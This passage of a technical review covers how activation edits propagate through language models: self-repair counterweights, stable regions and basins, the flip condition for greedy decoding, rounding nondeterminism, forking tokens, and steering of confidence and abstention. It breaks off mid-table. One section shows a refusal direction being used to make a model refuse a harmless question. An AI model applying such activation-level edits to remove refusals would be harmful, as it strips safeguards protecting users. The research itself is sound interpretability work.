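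An ordinary ablation sets a neuron to zero without controlling the size of the edit, so the same ablation can be mild on one prompt and extreme on another. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement (λ = 1) and −1 on its false partner (λ = −1). Setting it to zero gives λ = −0.5, which replaces the signal for "true" with a weaker signal for "false". If the two activations are 3 and 2, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −5, far outside the values that either statement produces.

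The researchers then measured how 81 later directions, most of them single neurons, responded to the core. With the core at dose λ, they replaced a direction's activation with the one it took on the partner statement, where they had dosed the core in the same way. The resulting fall in the margin is the direction's contribution, E. A positive E means that the direction supports the right answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. For λ between −1 and 1, they found that

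E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative γ a counterweight, because it pushes against the core, and one with a positive γ a relay, because it passes the core's signal on. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

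The table shows results for one counterweight in Gemma, a neuron in layer 38 that promotes the word "wrong". The figures are sums of the results for the true and false statements in each pair. The values in the third column come from extending a straight line through the first two measurements.

| Dose λ | Neuron's contribution | Straight line | Model's margin for the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
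| 1 (no edit) | −2.1 | −2.1 | 9.5 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| −3 | 3.3 | 4.3 | −2.3 |
| −5 | 3.8 | 7.5 | −5.6 |
| −7 | 3.9 | 10.8 | −7.1 |

In the unedited model, the neuron lowers the margin for the right answers. When the core signals the wrong answer, the neuron still opposes the core, which supports the right answer. A researcher who saw only the ablated model might think the neuron was compensating for the ablation. Beyond λ = −1, the neuron's contribution levels off, so the linear law no longer holds.

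To test the law, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9 per cent of a direction's response range. This counts against a sudden switch in these neurons, but it doesn't prove that the relationship is exactly linear, because other smooth curves could pass through the same points. Consistent with the law, a later direction's slope tended to be larger when the core's output lined up better with the weights through which that direction reads the stream, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But this alignment predicted a direction's effect in the unedited model about as well, so it isn't specific evidence for the slopes.

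Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single mechanism, the release of opposition that was already there. Patrawala and colleagues found opposition in undamaged models by a different method, which supports this. The late feed-forward networks in the Hydra study also fit, because they lowered the top answer's logit less after the ablation than before it. The attention layer that grew in importance looks more like a backup switching on. It could still follow the law if its own contribution was positive and its γ negative, but McGrath and colleagues did not vary the dose, so their data can't show whether it did.

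The claim of a single mechanism goes further than the evidence. Thirteen of the 81 directions had no reliable slope. The researchers also chose only directions whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ for other directions. They studied one task and one answer token in these four models. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-2 Small on sentences where it must name the person who receives something. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights, and the other three may work differently. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked.

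If the law also holds for steering, counterweights cancel a constant share of an edit, so a stronger edit still has a larger net effect. Ahmad and colleagues did not test doses above 1, which would strengthen the core's normal signal, as steering often does. The closest evidence comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who found that opposition grew almost in proportion when they doubled a layer's output.

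### Stable regions

Changing one or two neurons is a small edit. When researchers change the whole activation, the response can be far from linear. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last-token activations of two prompts, A and B, after the first layer and blended them:

h(t) = A + t(B − A)

They ran the remaining layers on 50 blends, with t going from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activation moved from its value for the first prompt. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the final activation barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For a sentence ending in either "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly steady rate.

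Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains stable regions, within which the output changes little, separated by sharp boundaries. Similar prompts seem to fall in the same region and dissimilar prompts in different ones. When the researchers blended activations from 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the output typically jumped more sharply in larger models and later in training, while in untrained models it changed almost linearly. The jump was less sharp when they blended activations after the seventh layer, which left fewer layers to act on them. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

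These experiments show what happens between two real activations. A steering direction may not lead from one real activation to another, so the experiments don't establish whether steering crosses such boundaries.

### Activation basins

An activation basin is a region within which later layers draw nearby activations together. This happens within a single pass through the model, unlike a repetition loop, a different kind of attractor that forms across generated tokens. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied the boundaries of these basins and how those boundaries relate to steering.

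To find basins, the researchers rotated an activation x by an angle θ towards some direction u, keeping its length the same:

x(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ and u both have length 1. The researchers passed each rotated activation through one or more layers and calculated how fast the output moved as the rotation angle θ changed. Where the speed is low, the layers pack neighbouring activations closely together compared with their surroundings, and where it is high, they spread them apart. The speed was low around the activations that the models computed from real text and peaked at rotations of about 90 degrees.

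On a path between two real activations, the speed was low near each one and high in between. The researchers call the high-speed stretch a barrier. They also generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Pairs of artificial activations generally lay in one basin, with no barrier between them. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. So the barriers reflect something about real activations beyond their mean and covariance.

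Some evidence also suggests that layers correct unusual activations. Real activations generally get longer as they pass through a model, but the artificial ones got shorter at many layers. After more layers, the artificial ones began to lengthen at the same rate as real ones, which suggests that the model had moved them to more usual regions. This doesn't show that an edited activation returns to where it started, because it could settle in a different basin. In some of these experiments, the researchers removed all the preceding text except a start marker to isolate the feed-forward networks.

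#### Refusal from an edit at one position

Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct along a refusal direction, the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests. Many response tokens had two basins along this direction. The model's activations lay in the basin on the compliance side when it answered "Why is the sky blue?" and in the other basin when it refused to explain how to poison someone.

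The researchers then asked about the sky again and moved only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the unedited activations of later tokens generally lay in the refusal basin too. Refusal steering usually applies a weaker edit to every token, so this example shows that one stronger edit can be enough. Because it covers only one request, it doesn't show how often such an edit works. It also doesn't show whether the later activations entered the basin because of the words already written or because of the altered keys and values in the cache.

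#### Choosing a strength for each token

To measure how much basins matter for steering, Finlayson and colleagues steered a Llama model from English to Chinese. They chose this task because a single token's script usually reveals its language. Their steering vector was the difference between average layer-16 activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia. As they moved activations along this vector, the next token was English while the activation was in the first basin and Chinese once it entered the second.

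A fixed strength might therefore fall short of the Chinese basin for one token and overshoot it for another. Their adaptive method calculates the speed along the steering direction for each activation and chooses the strength that moves the activation to the slowest point of the new basin. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often happens when the output is already Chinese, the method leaves the activation unchanged. The table shows the percentage of next tokens in each group under greedy decoding, with 10,000 test positions from each source. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to neither group.

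| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Not Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled difference | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

On Wikipedia, where the researchers had tuned the fixed strength, the adaptive method raised the share of Chinese tokens by only 1 percentage point. On other web text it raised the share by about 3 points, which they report in relative terms as 4 per cent more Chinese tokens and 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese ones. Tuning a single fixed strength helped much more than adapting the strength to each token. On Wikipedia, the adaptive method still scored 10 points below the result from using the best strength for each token, which they found by trying to minimise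 non-Chinese output directly. The slowest point of the basin is therefore a useful target but often not the best one.

The result supports a link between basins and output, because the method needs no tuning on examples of successful steering. But the researchers compared it only with fixed strengths, so another way of adapting the strength might work equally well. They also measured only the next token, not whether the model went on to write good Chinese. Some activations, mostly those partway through a word, produced no Chinese at any strength.

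### Do layers resist some directions more than others?

Basins could protect a model against any disturbance, or layers could treat meaningful directions differently. A theoretical argument supports the second possibility. Researchers commonly assume that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. If so, the features' directions must overlap slightly, and each active feature adds a little noise to others. To compute reliably, later layers would need to suppress this noise while still responding to real features.

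In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction by rotating activations at layer 2 towards various directions. They measured how far each activation had to turn before the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. Small turns had little effect, as in a stable region. Some directions came from pairs of texts that differed in a concept such as gender, wealth or language. They compared turns towards one of these directions with turns towards a mixture of two.

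They modelled the response as depending on

w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p

where v₁ and v₂ are the edit's components along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p = 2, then after adjusting for those sensitivities only the edit's overall size matters, so a mixture works as well as a pure direction. If p is above 2, the model responds less to a mixture than to a pure direction of the same size.

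The median p was 2.30 for concept directions, 2.19 for directions from an SAE, and 2.16 for directions that the researchers had optimised to have a large effect on later layers. It was close to 2 for random directions and other controls. The result for concept directions held in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. As the researchers rotated concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily towards 2.

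The difference is small. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an equal mixture of them must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as an edit along just one to have the same effect. At p = 2.3, that is about 5 per cent larger. The true difference could be greater, because concept directions found from examples only approximate the ones a model uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found p between 3 and 3.4 in a toy network whose exact feature directions they knew. When they used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6.

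They acknowledge that stable regions may have other causes, such as general robustness learned in training. Their preliminary attempts to discover features by searching for high values of p failed, because some of the directions they found did not behave like features. So a high p doesn't identify a good steering direction. The results do help explain why random edits usually do less than meaningful ones of the same size, as in Raj's steering experiments.

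### Why an edit made late can fail

Early edits can work better than late ones, even though more layers remain to weaken them. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found this on a task that asked Llama 3.1 8B about edits to its own activations. The researchers showed the model ten sentences, added a concept vector to the tokens of one, and asked which sentence they had changed. When they added the vector at layer 2, the model was right up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. When they added it at layer 11 or later, the model did no better than chance.

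Hahami and colleagues also tracked the edit through the model. The difference between the edited and unedited activations shrank roughly exponentially along the injected direction, and the edited activation as a whole came to point in almost the same direction as the unedited one. They conclude that the model recovers from the edit and that this helps explain why late edits fail.

Recovery alone can't explain this result, because an early edit passes through more layers and so has more time to decay. The researchers' other explanation, that a late edit leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, is more convincing. To trace this process, they used an easier version of the task, with five sentences and an edit at layer 2. Attention heads in layer 3 already responded most to the edited sentence. Yet the logit lens, applied to the last token, gave the right answer only 28 per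 cent of the time at layer 4, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance. This rose to 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. The information was therefore available by layer 3, but the model needed many more layers to use it.

The comparison between layers also doesn't account for differences in activation length. The researchers gave every concept vector a length of 1 and multiplied it by the same strengths at every layer. Activations usually get longer as they pass through a model, so an edit of the same strength is smaller relative to the activations in a late layer. Some of the failures at late layers may therefore come from relatively weaker edits.

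The decay along the injected direction could mean that later layers remove the edit, or that they convert it into changes in other directions that are more useful for the answer. Researchers who measure only the original direction could mistake a successful edit for one that faded.

Late edits may still steer text despite these failures. The task required the model to find which sentence had been disturbed and report that sentence's number, which takes several steps. An edit that directly promotes a word needs much less computation after it. This fits the earlier findings that output features are mostly in late layers, while function vectors work best in early ones.

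### Can the linear law and the basins both be right?

Ahmad and colleagues found responses that change steadily with the size of the edit, while the studies of stable regions and basins found flat stretches and sudden jumps. These results are compatible if the flat stretches still have a small slope. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added tiny random changes to a token's initial vector in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The changes grew in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to the size of the initial change raised to the power 0.993, where 1 would mean exact proportionality. So the response to a small edit can be linear yet look flat on a graph that also includes a large jump.

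The experiments also used edits of very different sizes. Ahmad and colleagues varied one or two neurons between their activations on two nearly identical statements. Janiak and colleagues replaced a whole activation with a blend of two, and saw the largest jumps when those two came from dissimilar prompts. With similar prompts, they too found a nearly linear change.

The effect of an edit also depends on how many layers follow it. The core neurons were in layers 18 to 33, and many of their counterweights were only a few layers later. Janiak and colleagues edited after the first layer, and the jumps they saw became smoother when they edited later. Small departures from linearity in each layer could build up into a sharp boundary over many layers.

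However, an edit can change an answer without any visible jump in the model's internal response. In all four of Ahmad and colleagues' models, the verdict was still correct at λ = −1, where the range of the linear law ends, and was wrong by λ = −3. In Llama, the combined margin for the right answers went from 7.8 without an edit to 3.7, −1.4, −6.8 and −12.3 at the doses in the earlier table. It fell by a similar amount at each step, including the one where the verdict changed. The printed answer still changes all at once, as in the soup example. In Gemma, the margin fell fastest at the step where the verdict changed and then levelled off, which is closer to the pattern expected at the edge of a basin.

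It is not yet clear whether Gemma's verdict crossed such an edge. Ahmad and colleagues measured counterweights and Finlayson and colleagues measured the speed of the output, but neither group measured both. Measuring both along the same direction would show whether the counterweights level off where a barrier begins. If they do, an edit strong enough to reach the barrier would meet little additional opposition there, and once the edit passed it, the later layers would draw the activation towards the new basin.

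## When does a changed probability become a different word?

Under greedy decoding, a changed probability produces a different word only if another token's logit rises above that of the original top token. Under sampling, any change in the probabilities can produce a different word, though the chance at each token is usually small. The same edit can therefore leave the greedy text unchanged but alter most sampled texts.

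### The flip condition

Suppose token A has the highest logit before an edit, and B is any other token. If the edit changes their logits by Δz_A and Δz_B, then B overtakes A exactly when

Δz_B − Δz_A > z_A − z_B

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove this condition in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* and acknowledge that it only rearranges the definition of greedy decoding. For a small edit δ to an activation, the left side is approximately g·δ, where the gradient g gives the rate at which B's logit gains on A's as each number in the activation changes. So, to first order, B overtakes A when g·δ exceeds the gap between their logits, which is the logit margin if B is the runner-up.

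Suppose a model continues "The sky was" with logits of 12.0 for "blue", 11.2 for "grey" and 9.0 for "red". The activation has two numbers, and g is (0.3, 0.1) for "grey" and (0.2, 1.0) for "red".

| Edit δ | Gain of "grey" on "blue" (gap 0.8) | Gain of "red" on "blue" (gap 3.0) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.7 | 1.4 | blue |
| (4, 2) | 1.4 | 2.8 | grey |
| (0, 4) | 0.4 | 4.0 | red |

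The last edit is shorter than the one before it, yet it moves "red" from third place to first. A small margin makes it easier for an edit to change the top word, but which word replaces it, if any, depends on the edit's direction.

The smallest edit that can close a gap m has length m/‖g‖ and points along g. An edit at an angle θ to g has to be 1/cos θ times as long. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with g, so an edit in that direction would have to be about 64 times as long. This helps explain why edits in random directions barely changed the answers in Raj's experiments. The estimate is reliable only for small edits, because the response of later layers can level off or jump suddenly when edits are large.

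### Lower confidence, same word

Logits of (3, 1, 0) give the top token a probability of about 0.84. Halving them to (1.5, 0.5, 0) lowers it to about 0.63, but the same token remains the most likely. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can never change a greedy choice, because it preserves their order. With sampling, however, halving the logits raises the chance of drawing one of the other two tokens from about 0.16 to 0.37.

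The halving also reduces the margin from 2 to 1. If a researcher edits an activation before the halving, the edit's effect on the margin is also halved, so flipping the word takes an edit of the same size as before.

Some neurons in real models do almost exactly this. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, in proportion to the neuron's activity. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layer, whose vectors are unusually long but have little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix multiplies anything along about a dozen directions by almost zero. The entropy neurons' vectors lie almost entirely along those directions.

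Their output still makes the activation longer, so the final normalisation step shrinks all the logits. Suppose a neuron adds a vector that is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and 1.7 times as long. The total length roughly doubles (√(1 + 1.7²) ≈ 2), so every logit roughly halves, as in the example.

To test this route, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average, once letting the normalisation divisor change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two versions changed the model's prediction error by about the same amount. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. In Llama 2 7B, ablating such neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the top token. These neurons come after the last attention operation, so editing one can affect later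 text only by changing a token. If the edit never changes the top token, greedy decoding produces the same text, even if the model's confidence changes a lot.

Entropy neurons seem to hedge a model's predictions by limiting its confidence. In one passage, GPT-2 Small wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and an entropy neuron's activity limited the error. To test the same neuron on repeated text, the researchers gave the model the same 100 tokens twice and capped the neuron's activity in the second copy at its average from the first. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more certain of the repetition.

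Later work supports the role of normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes GPT-2 models that were fine-tuned to work without their normalisation steps. These models were overconfident, and ablating their entropy neurons no longer had any effect. Part of the change may come from the fine-tuning, because the neurons also became less effective in a model fine-tuned with normalisation left in.

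Entropy neurons don't explain every difference in confidence. Models' confidence usually changes when developers train them further to follow instructions, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models have mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after this training. The neurons could still differ in how active they are. Entropy neurons also affect more than confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating them switched models between relying on the prompt and relying on memorised facts more often than ablating random neurons did. The unembedding matrix only approximately cancels what entropy neurons write, so a small direct effect remains, which could be enough to flip a choice between two nearly tied answers.

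### Small differences add up under sampling

Sampling has no margin to protect the original word. The relevant measure is the total variation distance between the unedited probabilities p and the edited probabilities q:

TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

Suppose the unedited model gives "tea" a probability of 60 per cent and "coffee" 40 per cent, and the edited model gives them 58 and 42. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0.02. A researcher can compare the models by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 and using it for both. Both models write "tea" if the number is below 0.58 and "coffee" if it is above 0.60. Between those values, the unedited model writes "tea" and the edited model writes "coffee". The models therefore agree 98 per cent of the time. No other way of matching the draws can make them agree more often, because the probability that both pick token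 i is at most the smaller of its probabilities in the two models, p_i and q_i, and these minimums add up to 1 − TV.

If the distance is 0.02 at every token, and each token gets a fresh random number, the chance that two texts are still identical after 100 tokens is at most

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

An edit that changes each next-token distribution by only 2 per cent will alter at least 87 per cent of 100-token texts. Many of the altered texts may differ only in wording.

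Without matched random numbers, the comparison would show almost nothing about the edit's effect. Two independent draws from the unedited model give the same word, "tea" or "coffee", 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while independent draws from the edited and unedited models match 51.6 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore use the same seeds, the numbers from which software generates its random draws, with and without the edit.

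Sharing a seed doesn't always make two runs agree as often as is theoretically possible. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of three tokens from (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.48, 0.25, 0.27). The total variation distance, which is the lowest possible rate of disagreement, is 0.02. But the boundaries between tokens move from 0.50 and 0.75 to 0.48 and 0.73, so if the software picks a token by where a random number falls, the runs differ 4 per cent of the time. Once the texts have diverged, the software applies the same random numbers to different probabilities, so the shared seed does little to make later tokens match. To measure an edit's effect on a behaviour such as refusal, researchers still need to run many seeds and count how often the behaviour occurs with and without the edit.

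### Rounding as a natural experiment

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, yet the same model and prompt can produce different greedy texts on different machines. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware or the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The resulting rounding errors act like tiny, undirected edits to every activation.

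In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which means greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different texts, but all 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

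The cause was the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of this software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding errors affect test results. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, and varied the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has rounding errors of up to about 0.4 per cent, while those of the 32-bit format FP32 are tens of thousands of times smaller. In BF16, one reasoning model's answers to more than 90 per cent of 500 maths problems diverged between at least two of the 12 setups, compared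 with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

Most of these divergences didn't change the score much. The model's accuracy on the 500 problems had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across setups in BF16. On AIME, a harder set, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 points, and answer length had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. AIME has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by 3.3 points.

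A small change in logits can change which word is most probable. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, a logit margin of ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125. In another run, the two were within 0.01 percentage points of each other, with "have" just ahead. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit could account for the change.

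#### Is it the size of the error or the size of the margin?

Du and colleagues ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format with smaller rounding errors. Across six models and three sets of problems, between 49 and 100 per cent of greedy texts differed between the two formats. In most models, the texts first differed at a median position between 34 and 50 tokens. The table compares TinyLlama's runs on 100 maths problems at the position where the texts split or, if they never did, at a matching position.

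| | 59 problems where the texts diverged | 41 where they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between late-layer activations | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Difference between all the logits together | 4.93 | 5.56 |
| Logit margin | 0.04 | 5.73 |

Given the flip condition, margins are almost certain to be small where the texts diverge. The disturbance was no larger at those points than where the texts agreed, which is a more informative result. Multiplying all the logits by a constant did not change how often the texts agreed, as expected from the same condition.

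Du and colleagues also tried to repair the flips by recomputing the logits in FP32 from the final activation whenever the margin was below 0.001. Identical texts rose from 41 to 63 out of 100, and recomputing only the top two logits worked equally well. In 29 of the 59 texts that had originally diverged, the margin at the split was above the threshold, so they did not recompute the logits there.

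The effect of a rounding error also depends on the token's probability p. When its logit changes by a small amount Δz, p changes by about

p(1 − p)Δz

Changing a token's logit by 0.08 moves a probability of 50 per cent by 2 percentage points, but a probability of 99 per cent by less than 0.1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, each run 50 times per prompt alongside varying other requests. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 10 and 90 per cent. Among the ten likeliest tokens at each step, about 90 per cent of probabilities varied by less than 0.01 points and about 1 per cent by as much as 5 points. So differences between two runs build up mostly at the few tokens where the model has several plausible options,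 rather than evenly as in the 2 per cent calculation.

#### What this means for testing edits

If an edit changes 60 per cent of a model's greedy texts, its effect may be no larger than that of changing the batch size. To interpret the figure, a researcher needs to know how often unedited runs differ from each other under the same conditions. A useful check is to run the editing code with a dose of zero, which should reproduce the unedited text exactly. An exact match is easier to get with FP32 or with software that is insensitive to batch size.

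Average accuracy can stay almost the same while individual answers change. When Du and colleagues switched a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters between BF16 and FP16, its accuracy on 100 maths problems was 27 per cent in one format and 28 per cent in the other, but 19 answers changed between right and wrong, 9 in one direction and 10 in the other. On programming problems, only 26 per cent of the same model's texts were identical in both formats, but the programs passed or failed the same tests 98 per cent of the time. How much rounding matters depends on the task and on whether the researcher counts changed texts, changed answers or changes in average accuracy.

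### Tokens that redirect the text

When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small change in their probabilities can change which one the model generates, but the difference may not matter. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true of Feynman's birthplace. At other tokens, the choice of word determines the final answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls these "forking tokens".

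To find them, they took one answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and went through it token by token. At each position, they substituted every alternative token that the model had given at least 5 per cent probability, up to ten, and generated 30 continuations from each. They recorded the final answers and looked for positions where the mix of answers changed abruptly. They did this for 30 questions in each of seven tasks.

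| Task | Answers with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths (AQuA) | 30% |
| Open-answer maths (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Short stories with a choice of two endings | 7% |
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% |

In one case, the model had to identify an American actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model named Mia Sara at the 34th token. After that, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. In a maths problem, the fork came after the words "weekly consumption". If the next token was an opening bracket, the most common final answer was $3,528, and with another continuation it was $504. (The correct answer was 21.)

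Some forks are less surprising than these. In one physics question, the change came where the model first wrote its numerical answer, so the token gave the result more than it redirected the reasoning. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each continuation by its probability, although sampling already favors likely continuations. A few very likely continuations may therefore dominate their estimates and make some changes look sharper than they are.

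Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether steering works better before a fork than after it. They asked Llama 3.2 3B for the percentage profit or loss on a book. The correct answer was a 3 per cent profit, but the model answered a 3 per cent loss. They started steering towards the correct answer at different points in the text and continued at every later token. They measured success as the share of ten continuations that reached the correct answer, minus the share expected without steering. Steering worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss" at token 114, after which success fell to nearly zero.

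The flip condition suggests that this could happen because having "loss" in the text widens the margins against "profit" at later tokens, so the same steering vector is no longer strong enough to overcome them. Zur and colleagues did not measure those margins.

Across token positions, steering success correlated (0.57) with the target answer's probability in the unsteered model, with both on logarithmic scales. The paper interprets this as evidence that a model is easiest to steer while it is uncertain. But the probability of one answer doesn't directly measure uncertainty, and a small intervention adds little probability to an answer that is almost impossible, as in Shafran and Geva's account of responsiveness. The study covered only four questions, chosen because the model was unsure of the answer, so it can't show how often a single word stops steering from working in ordinary text.

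## Does a model's internal confidence influence what it writes?

Editing a model's internal confidence can change the confidence expressed in its answers and how often it declines to answer. In the experiments that measured accuracy, these edits did not improve it. "Confidence" covers several quantities that often don't match, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

### Measures of confidence that disagree

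Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the confidence it states, by the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer, or by using a probe to read its activations. These three measures can differ from each other and from the model's actual accuracy.

A good measure should rank right answers above wrong ones, which researchers again score with the AUROC. A good measure should also be calibrated, so that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort N answers into groups by confidence and compute

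ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b. Suppose a model answers four questions with confidences of 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent and gets only the first two right. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it is overconfident, because its average confidence is 75 per cent and its accuracy is 50. Rescaling the numbers could fix the calibration, but rescaling can't fix a poor ranking.

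Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Forecasts it stated with 93 per cent confidence came true 70 per cent of the time, and those at 75 per cent came true 44 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a forecast would be correct. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The two ranked forecasts about equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), so the probe's advantage in this model was mainly better calibration. In GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, the probe also ranked forecasts better than the stated probabilities did (AUROC 0.783 against 0.691).

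Sarfati and colleagues read activations but did not edit them, so their results can't show whether the probed signal influences the forecast. When they removed a news article from the prompt or added a misleading one, the probe's reading and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84 per cent of cases. But the change of article could have affected each separately.

Token probabilities can be just as misleading. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2027) tested diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill in its tokens over several steps, usually the most probable ones first. Swapping letters in maths questions reduced the accuracy of one such model, LLaDA 8B, from 56 to 37 per cent. The average confidence of its answers, calculated from their token probabilities, fell only from 0.988 to 0.982, and the AUROC for using that confidence to distinguish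 correct answers from incorrect ones fell from 0.67 to 0.58. A probe on the activations of the answer tokens reached 0.67 on the same altered questions, so the activations contained information about correctness that the token probabilities did not reflect.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use confidence to decide when to abstain from answering. They first gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. To measure confidence, they took the probability each model gave its chosen option and calibrated it to match the model's accuracy, using a temperature fitted on other questions. For OpenAI's GPT-4o the temperature was 4.1, which reduces a 98 per cent preference between two options to about 72 per cent. The researchers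 also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated with the calibrated confidence at only 0.3 to 0.4.

The models then received the same questions with a fifth option that let them abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57 per cent of them. Its calibrated confidence from the first round predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. At a confidence of about 77 per cent, it was as likely to answer as to abstain. In all four models, adding stated confidence improved the prediction further, even though stated confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

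Probes gave similar results. The researchers trained them on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before the answer, in the round without an abstain option. The probes explained 58 per cent of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39 per cent of the variance in stated confidence, but they were poor at predicting whether the answer would be right (AUROC of 0.59). The information they extracted about correctness also did not help to predict abstention once the researchers controlled for the two confidence measures. So Gemma's decisions seem to follow its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified.

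#### Steering abstention

To test causation, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma. For each question that it had answered correctly with the abstain option available, they calculated

m = (confidence in the best answer) − (confidence in abstaining)

The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations on 25 questions with a high m and on 25 with a low m. It was added at the last token before the answer, in one layer at a time, on 500 other questions. The relative doses were only 0.015 to 0.06.

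Without an edit, Gemma abstained on 28.2 per cent of these questions. The table gives averages over edits in layers 30 to 40. Its last two rows are calculated from the accuracy on answered questions, which was 59.2 per cent with the low-confidence edit and 53.7 per cent with the high-confidence edit.

| Outcome | Strongest low-confidence edit | Strongest high-confidence edit |
|---|---|---|
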